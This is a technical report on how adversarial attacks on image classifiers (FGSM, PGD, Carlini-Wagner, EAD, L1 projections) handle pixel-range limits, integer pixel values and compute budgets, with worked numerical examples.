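# Pixel range, time limits and whole-number pixel values in adversarial attacks on image models

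## What an attack optimises and what makes an input valid

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a label such as "dog" or "washer" to a picture. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the model give a wrong output, and the perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In that paper, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found such inputs for every picture they tried, with changes that a person could hardly see. In one demonstration, AlexNet, an early deep network for photographs, labelled a whole column of altered pictures "ostrich".

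An adversarial attack is the procedure that finds the perturbation. Most attacks on image models search for it by optimising over real numbers, but an image file stores pixels as whole numbers within a fixed range. An attack that ignores this difference can return values that the file cannot store.

### From file to model

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with one number for each of the red, green and blue channels. In the common 8-bit format, each number is an integer from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the maximum). Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, describe their images this way, as a block of integers with a width, a height and a depth. The network they attacked, Inception v3, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so one input is 268,203 numbers.

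Networks generally work on fractions rather than these integers, so software has to convert them first. PyTorch's traditional tool for this is *ToTensor*, which divides integers between 0 and 255 by 255 to get floating-point numbers between 0.0 and 1.0. PyTorch now recommends a newer pair of functions, which give the same output up to floating-point precision. One step on the integer scale, called a pixel level, becomes 1/255, or about 0.0039.

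Other models use other scales. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fooled the network GoogLeNet with a change of 0.007 per value. They equate this change with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion. It is nearly twice 1/255, the smallest step on a 0 to 1 scale, so GoogLeNet's inputs must span a wider range. Readers therefore need to know the scale to interpret a perturbation size. From here on, this report uses a scale of 0 to 1 unless it gives values in levels.

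After the conversion, the model's arithmetic no longer depends on the file format. The network multiplies and adds whatever numbers it receives, so it processes 1.03, −0.04 or 0.50001 just as it processes 128/255.

### The optimisation problem

Training a classifier needs a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly on an example. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label: about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. An attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the picture:

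maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

Here x is the original image written out as d numbers, y its correct label, θ the weights, L the loss and δ the perturbation. The first condition limits the size of the perturbation to at most ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget. The double bars denote the norm used to measure that size. The second condition keeps each of the d numbers between 0 and 1.

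The size limit is there because without it the problem is trivial. An attacker could swap the picture of a dog for a picture of an aeroplane, and the model would be right to change its answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, accordingly pick their set of allowed perturbations so that it captures perceptual similarity. Norms are a crude stand-in for what people see, as Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, readily concede, but they are easy to compute. For a positive, finite p the p-norm is

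‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p)

and attacks on images use four measures from this family:

- L0 is the number of values that differ from the original. The formula does not cover p = 0, so one simply counts. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so that a change to all three colours of one pixel scores 1; some other work counts each channel and would score it 3.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
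- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of squares.
- L-infinity (L∞) is the largest single change. It puts a ceiling on every value and no limit on how many values move.

The four norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. Changing one value of a greyscale image from black to white gives a perturbation of size 1 in all four. Shifting every number in an Inception input by a single level, a change nobody would see, gives an L∞ of 0.0039, but an L2 of about 2.0, an L1 of about 1,050 and an L0, counted by channel, of 268,203. So "within ε" is incomplete unless the norm is named, and a budget that is generous in one norm can be tiny in another. A common budget is 8/255, or eight levels, in L∞.

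The problem above is that of a fixed-budget attack: ε is given, and the attack looks for the largest error inside it. A minimum-norm attack turns the question round and looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error at all. Szegedy and colleagues posed it this way at the outset, with a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ over r, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

where f(x + r) is the label that the model assigns, r is the perturbation and m is the number of values. They could not solve this exactly. They minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for label l, and searched over the weight for a close image that the model assigned to l. The range condition stayed in place throughout, so the pixel range has been part of the problem from the first paper on.

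In *AttackBench*, a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) treat fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks as two ways of handling the same trade-off, in which more confident errors tend to need larger perturbations. Fixed-budget attacks are reported with a success rate at the given ε, and minimum-norm attacks with a mean or median perturbation size. The perturbation sizes for individual images also give the success rate at any ε, by counting how many are no larger than ε. Suppose a minimum-norm attack fools a model on four images at L∞ distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09. Its success rate is then 50% at 8/255 (about 0.031) and 75% at 0.05. The perturbation sizes can't be recovered from a single success rate, which is one reason Cinà and colleagues compare attacks over the whole range of budgets.

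### One gradient step

The simplest fixed-budget attack is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function reduces each entry to +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel value with a nonzero entry moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

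For small changes the loss is roughly linear, growing by g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d, where the g's are the gradient's entries and the δ's are the changes to the image's values. If no change may exceed ε in absolute value, each term is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, however small gᵢ is. The attack can therefore discard the gradient's magnitudes and keep only its signs. The total gain is ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. That sum has one term for each value in the image, so hundreds of thousands of tiny increases add up, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues explain why imperceptible changes do so much damage.

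The fast gradient sign method takes one backward pass through the network. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A budget of 0.25 is about 64 pixel levels, which would be very large for a photograph. They defend this choice by arguing that nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank, and that people can still read the altered digits easily.

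If a pixel's value is 0, meaning no ink, and the gradient's sign is negative, the formula with ε = 0.25 changes the value to −0.25, which is not a valid pixel value. The formula doesn't prevent this because the straight-line argument behind it involves only ε and the gradient. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes clipping to the expected input range as a setting that users could switch on in CleverHans, an early software library of attacks.

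### Three pixels

A small calculation shows both ways an attack can leave the set of images. It applies one fast gradient sign step, with ε = 0.05 and signs plus, minus and plus, to the values 250, 3 and 128 from an 8-bit image. On the integer scale, 0.05 is 12.75 levels.

| Original value | Change the attack asks for | Result | After clipping and rounding | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | +12.75 | 262.75 | 255 | +5 |
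| 3 | −12.75 | −9.75 | 0 | −3 |
| 128 | +12.75 | 140.75 | 141 | +13 |

Two of the three results are outside the range, and none is an integer. To save the picture, we have to clip the values (replace anything above 255 with 255 and anything below 0 with 0) and then round them to the nearest integer. This gives 255, 0 and 141.

The resulting perturbation differs from the one the attack computed. The bright and dark pixels change by less than half the computed amount, and the L2 norm of the whole perturbation falls from 0.087 to 0.056. The middle pixel moves 13 levels, or 0.051, which is slightly over the budget of 0.05. To stay strictly within ε, it would have to stop at 140.

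The saved picture may not still fool the model. The attack raised the loss at (262.75, −9.75, 140.75), but the model will receive (255, 0, 141). The difference may not matter much when ε is large, but when perturbations are around one level, rounding can undo the attack completely.

### Many steps, with a correction after each

The straight-line approximation is only good close to the original image, so a natural improvement is to take several small steps and recompute the gradient each time. Kurakin and colleagues did this under the name basic iterative method. Mądry and colleagues write it in the general form that most people now know as projected gradient descent, or PGD:

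xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, and α is the step size, normally smaller than ε. Π stands for projection, which moves a point to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. (The word "descent" is a leftover from training. The attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.)

If the constraints are an L∞ budget and the pixel range, the projection is very simple, because each value has its own lower and upper limit and one can treat it separately. Kurakin and colleagues give it in pixel levels, for an original value X and a proposed value X′:

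Clip(X′) = min{255, X + ε, max{0, X − ε, X′}}

The same formula appears in surveys such as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). Applied to the bright pixel above, it gives min{255, 262.75, max{0, 237.25, 262.75}} = 255, which is within the valid range. Applied to the middle pixel, it gives 140.75, which is still fractional because projection onto a range doesn't round values. Kurakin and colleagues set α to exactly one level, which happens to avoid fractions if the original pixel values and ε are integers, since each step is then +1, 0 or −1. Most later attacks use fractional steps.

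Kurakin and colleagues tested both methods on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The one-step method halved the share of images that Inception v3 labelled correctly, even at the smallest values of ε. Raising ε had little further effect until it passed 32 levels, and accuracy approached zero only near 128, where the noise had made the pictures unrecognisable to people as well. The iterated version found finer perturbations, and it confused the classifier more often when ε was below 48 levels. It also needed more computation, because it took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which means 20 gradient calculations at ε = 16 instead of one. Kurakin and colleagues say they chose the number of steps partly to keep the computation manageable.

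Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjecture that no attack that uses only gradients will find much better solutions than PGD. The evidence covers only MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs), but it suggests that more restarts of the same attack eventually add little.

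### The three constraints

An attack that someone could actually carry out with an image file faces three separate limits, besides the budget ε:

- The box constraint requires every pixel value to stay between a fixed minimum and maximum, usually 0 and 1 or 0 and 255. (The name comes from optimisation and has nothing to do with "black-box" attacks, in which the attacker sees only the model's outputs.)
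- The discretisation constraint requires every pixel value to be one of the levels that a file can store, which for 8-bit images means the integers from 0 to 255.
- The compute budget limits the seconds, iterations or queries that the attack may use, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the attacked model or, for a black-box attacker, one request for an output.

Papers often include only the pixel range in the optimisation problem. Carlini and Wagner require x + δ to lie in [0, 1]ⁿ so that the result is "a valid image". A few pages later they add that the pixels of a valid image must also be integers from 0 to 255, but they leave this condition out of their formulation and round afterwards. "Valid" therefore has a weaker and a stronger sense, and a success rate measured on real-valued arrays need not hold for storable images with integer pixels.

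Researchers agree less on whether the definition should include a compute budget at all. *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of the field by Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), considers only attackers with no hardware limits. Mądry and colleagues want the attack model to include the attacker's computational power, and compare this with cryptography, where a cipher only has to withstand adversaries with a realistic amount of computing time. The second view seems better for measured success rates, since every real experiment uses a finite amount of compute.

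The pixel range and the whole-number requirement restrict which inputs are valid, while a time limit restricts the attacker's search. Anyone can check the first two from the finished array, but not the third, because an image that took a week to find may be identical to one that took a second. A failed attack does not show whether any storable image within ε fools the model. If none does, more time will not help, but if the attack merely ran out of queries, such an image may well exist. There are too many candidates to settle this by trying them all. For an Inception input with no values at the ends of the range, a budget of a single level in L∞ already allows 3 to the power of 268,203 different images.

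## Keeping pixel values within their range

Clipping a finished image can undo the attack, so most attacks enforce the pixel range during the search. The method depends largely on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the image.

### A solver that accepts bounds

Szegedy and colleagues' attack, the first, used an optimiser that handles limits on pixel values directly, so it needed no separate way to enforce them. The optimiser was box-constrained L-BFGS, usually written L-BFGS-B, where the final B stands for bounds. It uses the last few steps and gradients to estimate how the slope changes, which lets it choose a better step than it could from the latest gradient alone. At each iteration, it works out which values belong at a limit, holds them there and optimises over the others. For example, if following the gradient would make a white pixel brighter still, the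 solver keeps that pixel at 1 and calculates the step for the remaining pixels.

Szegedy and colleagues used this method to reduce the accuracy of six small MNIST models on their training images to 0%, with root-mean-square changes of between 0.058 and 0.14 per pixel, or roughly 15 to 36 levels. Goodfellow and colleagues agreed that the method reliably finds adversarial examples, but objected that training a model on such examples required a computationally intensive constrained optimisation inside the training loop.

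L-BFGS later failed against defensive distillation, a training method that pushes a network's output probabilities extremely close to 0 or 1. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient on a distilled network is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The solver then stops where it started. L-BFGS worked again with a different loss, so its handling of the bounds did not cause the failure.

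Most later attacks of this kind use Adam, an optimiser that researchers normally use to train networks. For each pixel value, with g as the latest gradient, Adam computes (leaving out some small corrections)

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

change = −α · m / √v

The first line keeps a running average of recent gradients, called momentum, so a pixel that has been moving in one direction tends to keep moving that way. The second line keeps a running average of the squared gradients. Dividing the first average by the square root of the second makes the step roughly α in size, whether the gradients are large or tiny.

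Adam's formulas don't limit pixel values, so an update can move a pixel out of range, to 1.03 for example, and nothing in Adam corrects it. Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam. All three produced equally good adversarial examples, but Adam converged much faster, so they used it almost exclusively and had to keep the pixels in range by other means.

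### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner wanted to break defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their L2 attack is a minimum-norm attack with a chosen wrong label t:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , 0 )

Z(x′) is the list of logits, the scores the network computes for each class just before converting them to probabilities. Logits keep a usable gradient on a distilled network. The function f measures how far the score for t is below the highest of the other scores, and it reaches zero once t's score matches that highest score. The optimiser then has only the first term left to reduce, so it shrinks the perturbation. Replacing the 0 with a negative number, −κ, makes the attack continue until t's score is higher than all the others by a margin of κ.

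The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to changing the label relative to keeping the perturbation small. If c is too small, the image barely changes, and if it is too large, the early steps ignore the size of the perturbation. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works, which they found came within 5% of the best achievable distance 70% of the time. They also start from several random points near the original image, because gradient descent can settle in a poor local minimum.

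The attack also has L0 and L∞ variants. The L0 variant runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributes least to the wrong label, fixes that pixel at its original value, and repeats until the L2 attack no longer finds an adversarial example. Penalising only the largest change makes gradient descent oscillate between two pixels, so the L∞ variant penalises every change above a limit and lowers the limit by a tenth whenever all the changes are below it.

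The L2 attack on Inception v3, with randomly chosen target labels, succeeded on every image with a mean L2 distance of 0.96. Shifting every number in the image by one level gives a distance of about 2.0, more than twice as large. Rounding matters when changes are this small. If the attack needs repair after rounding, Carlini and Wagner run a greedy search over whole pixel values.

The attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so its result may be longer than a given ε. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) describes a common workaround, which is to project the final perturbation onto the set of perturbations with L2 length at most ε. This keeps the perturbation within the limit, but a shortened perturbation may no longer change the label.

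### Three ways to hold the limits

Carlini and Wagner compared three methods for keeping x + δ between 0 and 1. A bright pixel with a value of 0.98 can illustrate each one.

The simplest is to take a step and then clip, as PGD does:

xₜ₊₁ = min(max(xₜ + uₜ, 0), 1)

where uₜ is the change that the optimiser proposes. If uₜ is +0.05, the pixel goes to 1.03 and comes back to 1. With plain gradient descent that is the end of the matter, and the pixel moves down again as soon as the gradient changes direction. An optimiser with momentum, however, still has the full +0.05 in its memory, although the pixel only moved 0.02.

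Suppose each proposed change to a pixel is 90% of the previous one plus a contribution from the latest gradient, and the gradient has now reversed, contributing −0.01 each time. The next three proposed changes are +0.035, +0.0215 and +0.00935, and clipping cancels them all. Only the fourth, −0.0016, moves the pixel off the limit. The pixel stays there until then because the optimiser carries over part of earlier changes that clipping had also cancelled. More generally, Carlini and Wagner note that clipping changes the input to the next iteration in a way that a complicated update rule doesn't account for.

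Another option is to leave the variable alone and clip only the copy that goes into the model:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(min(max(x + δ, 0), 1))

The optimiser's variable can now sit at 1.03 while the network receives 1, and nothing interferes with the momentum. But the network would also receive 1 if the variable were at 1.02 or 1.30. Small changes to the variable therefore have no effect on f, and the gradient for that pixel is exactly zero, even though darkening the pixel to 0.9 might help a great deal. The size term in the formula still pulls δ towards zero, so the pixel may eventually drift back into range. A fixed-budget attack with no size term would have nothing to bring it back.

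The last device removes the limits by changing the variable. Instead of adjusting δ, the attack adjusts a new number wᵢ for each pixel value and sets

δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1) − xᵢ

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, lies between −1 and 1, so setting the new pixel value xᵢ + δᵢ to ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1) keeps it between 0 and 1 for every wᵢ. Adam can then change w freely without producing an invalid pixel, and no clipping interferes with its running averages of past gradients. Carlini and Wagner describe this as a smoothed version of clipping inside the objective, without the flat regions. The slope becomes very small when the pixel value is near 0 or 1, but it never reaches zero for finite w.

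"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" tested all three methods of keeping pixel values in range with each of seven choices of f, on 1,000 random cases. Each case had 20 rounds of search for c, with 10,000 Adam steps per round. On MNIST, with the f given above, attacks using any of the three methods succeeded every time.

| Target label | Clip after each step | Clip inside the objective | tanh |
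|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest wrong label | 1.95 | 2.18 | 1.94 |
| Random wrong label | 3.41 | 4.11 | 3.47 |
| Hardest wrong label | 5.89 | 7.50 | 6.03 |

The entries are mean L2 distances, so lower is better for the attacker. Clipping inside the objective gives the largest distance in every row, about 18% larger than tanh's for random labels. Clipping after each step performs almost the same as tanh and is slightly better in two of the three rows. The momentum problem evidently did little harm here, perhaps because three wasted steps don't matter much in a run of 10,000.

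The choice of loss affected the results far more than the method of keeping pixels in range. With tanh and random labels, the mean distance was 4.35 for cross-entropy and 3.47 for the logit-based f. When Carlini and Wagner computed the same difference from probabilities instead of logits, tanh succeeded in only 44% of cases, compared with 63% for clipping inside the objective and 74% for clipping after each step. Tanh's mean distance in that test was low, at 3.22, but it covers only the successes, which were presumably the easy cases. This comparison therefore does not show that tanh finds closer adversarial examples than ordinary clipping, although the published L2 attack uses tanh and later papers copied it.

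### Bright and dark pixels under tanh

The tanh substitution has a side effect that the formula makes easy to calculate. If p is the pixel value, its rate of change with respect to w is

dp/dw = ½(1 − tanh²w) = 2p(1 − p)

This is largest for mid-grey and falls towards zero at both ends of the range.

| Pixel value p | w | dp/dw | Speed relative to mid-grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
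| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.18 | about 1/3 |
| 0.98 | 1.95 | 0.039 | about 1/13 |
| 254/255 | 2.77 | 0.0078 | 1/64 |

For the same small change in w, a pixel at 0.98 therefore changes about 13 times less than a mid-grey one. If w rises by 0.1, the mid-grey pixel goes from 0.5 to 0.55, almost 13 levels, while the bright pixel goes from 0.98 to 0.9836, less than one level. This gap shrinks as the bright pixel moves away from the edge of the range. Lowering it from 0.98 to 0.93 takes a change of 0.65 in w, 6.5 times the 0.10 it takes to lower a mid-grey pixel by the same amount.

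The slowdown also depends on the optimiser. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to w is the gradient with respect to the pixel multiplied by dp/dw. Plain gradient descent therefore applies dp/dw twice, once in the size of the step in w and again when w is converted back to a pixel value, so the bright pixel changes about 163 times more slowly. Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, which largely cancels one of the two factors and leaves the slowdown of 13 times.

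A pixel at exactly 0 or 1 has no finite w, because tanh reaches −1 and 1 only at infinity. This is a problem when the attack starts from the original image, since it must compute w from each pixel value p with the inverse formula w = ½ ln(p / (1 − p)). The formula takes the logarithm of zero for a black pixel and divides by zero for a white one. Such pixels are common, since blank paper in MNIST is exactly 0 and any overexposed patch of a photograph is exactly 1.

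Carlini and Wagner mention in a footnote that they scale by slightly more than ½ to avoid the division by zero. If the code applies that scaling on both sides of mid-grey, the curve extends just beyond 0 and 1, so pure black and pure white both get a finite w. Shrinking the image very slightly towards mid-grey before taking the inverse has much the same effect.

Either fix gets rid of the infinity, but the pixel still changes very slowly. Suppose the code replaces tanh w = 1 with 0.999999. Then w is about 7.25, and dp/dw is one millionth, half a million times smaller than for a mid-grey pixel. To darken the pixel by a single level, w has to fall to 2.77, which takes about 450 steps of 0.01. An attack with 10,000 steps has enough time for that, which may be why tanh did so well on MNIST, where nearly every pixel starts at or near an end of the range. An attack with 20 steps of that size would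 leave such pixels practically unchanged, and someone who saw it fail might wrongly conclude that the model is robust.

Other S-shaped functions would also keep pixels in range. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) considered the sigmoid and the arctangent for *Daedalus*, an attack that floods object detectors with false detections. They chose tanh because it generally gives larger gradients and so converges faster. Tanh has little advantage over the sigmoid, which is the same curve stretched to twice the width, so doubling the step in w makes up the difference. The arctangent is a worse choice for images because, when it is scaled to the range from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.98 changes about 250 times more slowly than a mid-grey one.

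The main attraction of tanh is that it lets an attack use optimisers that don't support bounds. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adopts it for this reason.

### One interval for each pixel

The original substitution enforces the pixel range and nothing else. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*, extended it to hold an L∞ budget as well. The limits for each pixel value are the same ones that PGD's projection uses:

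a = max(x − ε, 0) and b = min(x + ε, 1)

They then fit the tanh curve to that interval instead of to the whole range:

x′ = ½(b − a) · tanh(w) + ½(b + a)

Whatever w is, x′ stays between a and b, so it satisfies both limits. Since ε already controls the size of the change, the attack can also drop the size term and minimise only the loss. Liu and colleagues report that this made the attack much faster. They tried several optimisers and, like Carlini and Wagner, settled on Adam. On ImageNet, they made Inception v3 assign the chosen label to every test image with no change larger than two levels. With a limit of one level, they succeeded on over 70% of the images.

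The smaller interval also removes most of the difference in speed. With ε = 8/255, a pixel at 0.98 may move between 0.949 and 1. At its original value, dp/dw is 0.024, compared with 0.031 for a mid-grey pixel, so the bright pixel is slower by a factor of 1.3 instead of 13.

A pure white pixel still needs an infinite w, because its value of 1 is at the end of its interval. Liu and Lyu (2024), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup*, use the same formula in different notation, but avoid this problem by drawing the starting w at random from a bell curve centred on 0 instead of computing it with the inverse. The attack then begins from a slightly noisy image within the budget.

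The interval version also slows down near the edges of the budget. An L∞ attack often needs to change pixel values by the full ε, as the fast gradient sign method does, but tanh only approaches that limit. Getting 99% of the way from the middle of the interval to its end requires a w of about 2.65, so steps have to be much larger than in pixel space. Liu and Lyu used a step size of 1.0 for their ten-step attack, while the competing attacks, which adjusted pixels directly, used 0.007.

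An attack that uses tanh was tested on transfer, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and tries it on another. Images computed on ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 in 90.8% of cases, against 76.6% for the best of five competing attacks. It is impossible to say how much of that gain comes from tanh, because the attack also mixes regions of transformed images and adapts its step size for each pixel.

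### Clipping in current attacks

Clipping is the usual way to keep pixel values within their range. In *TACO*, Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli (2025) call PGD-based methods standard in adversarial machine learning because clipping after each update keeps the result within pixel ranges and norm limits. Liu and Lyu describe the usual practice as two clips, one for the perturbation budget and one for the pixel range, which their tanh version replaces. There is little reason to replace clipping in basic PGD, because each step depends only on the current gradient and there is no momentum for clipping to disrupt.

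Some attacks also have good reasons to avoid tanh. In *EAD*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) added an L1 penalty, β times the sum of absolute changes, to the Carlini-Wagner objective to leave many pixels unchanged. With tanh, changing β barely affected the results. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the L1 penalty having no derivative at zero change, since the tanh substitution works poorly with penalties of that kind.

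A later attack works directly on pixel values again and includes the clipping in each step. After an ordinary gradient step gives a pixel the value z, the attack compares z with the pixel's original value x₀. If they differ by at most β, the attack resets the pixel to x₀. Otherwise, it moves z towards x₀ by β and clips the result to the allowed range.

EAD also uses momentum, and it avoids the trouble described above by calculating the momentum from points that it has already clipped:

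yₖ₊₁ = xₖ₊₁ + (k / (k + 3)) · (xₖ₊₁ − xₖ)

Here xₖ and xₖ₊₁ are successive images after clipping, and y is the point from which the next gradient step starts. If a step would move a pixel from 0.98 to 1.03, clipping stops it at 1, and the momentum is based on the actual change of 0.02 rather than the full 0.05. If the pixel stays at 1 for another step, its momentum is zero. The point y can lie slightly outside the range, so the model may process an invalid image during the search, but the final image is always one of the clipped x's.

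Other attacks account for the pixel range when they calculate a step. The attack in *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (2019) does this when it calculates the move that takes the image to the model's decision boundary, and it ends with only moves of this type so that the final image is valid. The attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) approximates the boundary as a flat surface and finds the nearest point on it that lies within the pixel range.

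Adam and clipping still make an uneasy pair. Dimitriu and colleagues use Adam to design a camouflage texture that hides a truck from object detectors, and every value of the texture has to stay between 0 and 1. They argue that clipping after each step loses gradient information when many values go out of range, and they limit Adam's proposed update before applying it instead. With T as the current value, Δ as Adam's update and η as the step size, their rule is

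T ← T − η · min(max(Δ, −T), 1 − T)

As printed, the rule does not strictly keep values in range, because it subtracts the update but uses limits, −T and 1 − T, that would be right for adding it. For example, a value at 0 with an update of 0.5 and the paper's step size of 0.006 ends at −0.003. Limits of T − 1 and T would prevent this for any step size up to 1. Even then, the rule would limit the update only after Adam had computed it, so Adam's running averages would still include every gradient that pushes a value past its limit, as they do with ordinary clipping. EAD addresses this cause more directly by computing momentum from clipped points.

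## When the pixel range and the size limit interact

A fixed-budget attack must return an image that is within the perturbation budget ε of the original and has every pixel in the valid range. The images within distance ε form a ball around the original, and the valid images form a box. Most attacks enforce the two limits one after the other, and whether this gives the nearest allowed image depends on the norm used to measure distance.

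Under an L∞ limit, the budget and the pixel range combine into one interval per value, as in PGD's projection. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) proves that clipping to one and then the other, in either order, gives the nearest point in that interval. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.98, the budget is 8/255, and a step takes the pixel to 1.2. Clipping to the budget gives about 1.011, and clipping that to the range [0, 1] gives 1. In the other order, the first clip gives 1, which is already within the budget.

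The other norms add up changes across the whole image, so all the pixels share one size limit. If the pixel range cuts one pixel's change short, the others can change more without exceeding that limit. An attack that clips to the pixel range as its last step doesn't reassign the unused part of the limit to other pixels.

### Two pixels in L2

An attack on the two-pixel image x = (0.9, 0.5) might have an L2 budget of 0.5 and produce the change (0.8, 0.8). This change has a length of 1.13, which exceeds the budget, and it would also push both pixels above 1.

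Projecting onto an L2 ball shrinks every change by the same factor. Here the factor is 0.442, which gives (0.354, 0.354). The first pixel can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches white, so clipping leaves (0.1, 0.354). The clipped change has a length of 0.367, or 73% of the budget.

The exact projection shrinks the changes less, because clipping will also reduce their length. Multiplying them by 0.612 gives (0.490, 0.490), and clipping then gives (0.1, 0.490), whose length is exactly 0.5. The second pixel moves 38% further than before, and both constraints still hold.

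Reversing the order comes close to this. Clipping the proposal to the range gives (0.1, 0.5), and shrinking that to length 0.5 gives (0.098, 0.490). Liang and colleagues show that neither order is exact in L2 in general, but both always end at an allowed image. Clipping can only shorten a change, so it never breaks the budget, and shrinking moves each pixel towards its original value, so it never moves a clipped pixel out of the range. In their experience, clipping first gives a much better approximation.

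The error is usually small at the L2 budgets that researchers use. On CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, the standard L2 budget is 0.5. Spread evenly, this budget changes each value by about 2.3 pixel levels, so the pixel range only restricts changes to values that are already almost black or white. L1 budgets are much larger, so Croce and Hein (2021) expect the range to matter most for L1 attacks. *Mind the Box*, their paper, uses an L1 budget of 12.

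### The exact projection in L1

Projecting onto an L1 ball subtracts the same amount, λ, from the size of every change, and sets a change to zero if it is smaller than λ. The right λ is the one that brings the total down to ε. With v as the proposed change and δ as the result:

|δᵢ| = max(|vᵢ| − λ, 0)

If the attack then clips to the range, it loses part of the total, as in L2. Croce and Hein put the range inside the formula instead. Let γᵢ be the distance from the original value to the end of the range in the direction of the proposed change. Then

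|δᵢ| = max(min(|vᵢ| − λ, γᵢ), 0)

and λ is chosen so that these sizes, already limited by the range, add up to ε. If they total no more than ε with λ = 0, clipping alone is enough.

For the same two pixels and proposal, with an L1 budget of 0.5, projecting onto the ball gives (0.25, 0.25), with λ = 0.55. Clipping then reduces this to (0.1, 0.25), which uses 70% of the budget. The exact projection gives (0.1, 0.4), with λ = 0.4. Clipping to the range before projecting doesn't solve the problem in L1 either. It gives (0.05, 0.45), which uses the whole budget but is further from the proposal than the exact projection is.

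Finding λ takes time proportional to d log d, the same as projecting onto the ball alone. As λ grows, the total falls along a series of straight lines, and the slope changes only when a value comes off its limit or returns to its original level. Each of these happens at most once per value, so the algorithm sorts 2d numbers (6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image) and goes through them in order until the total reaches ε. Parts of this were known from *L1 Projections with Box Constraints* (2010), which treats the general problem and finds it tractable when each interval of allowed values contains zero. This is always true for changes to a valid image, because leaving a pixel unchanged is allowed.

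Croce and Hein name two attacks on image models that nevertheless used the approximation: SLIDE, introduced in Tramèr and Boneh's *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), and the L1 attack in Maini, Wong and Kolter's *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019). Croce and Hein prove that the approximation never ends further from the original image than the exact projection, and that under fairly weak conditions it ends strictly closer. As a result, the attack has difficulty reaching some allowed images, in particular many that use the full budget.

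They also simulated single steps from random images. When a step changed fewer than about 50 values, projecting and then clipping left the image far inside the ball, while the exact projection kept it on the surface. A budget of 12 spread over ten values would move each by 1.2, which is more than the entire pixel range, so clipping would remove much of the change. SLIDE changes about 31 values at each step on CIFAR-10.

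### Why the usual steepest step is wrong

The fast gradient sign method takes the step that most increases a linear approximation of the loss within an L∞ limit. Under an L1 limit, the best step puts the entire change on the value with the largest gradient, because L1 counts each unit of change equally wherever it is made. With ε = 12, that means changing one value by 12, although no pixel value can change by more than 1.

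When pixel values range from 0 to 1, a valid perturbation with an L1 size of 12 must change at least 12 values. Changing only 12 is enough if each goes from black to white or from white to black. If the values start at mid-grey, each can move by at most 0.5, so the perturbation must change at least 24.

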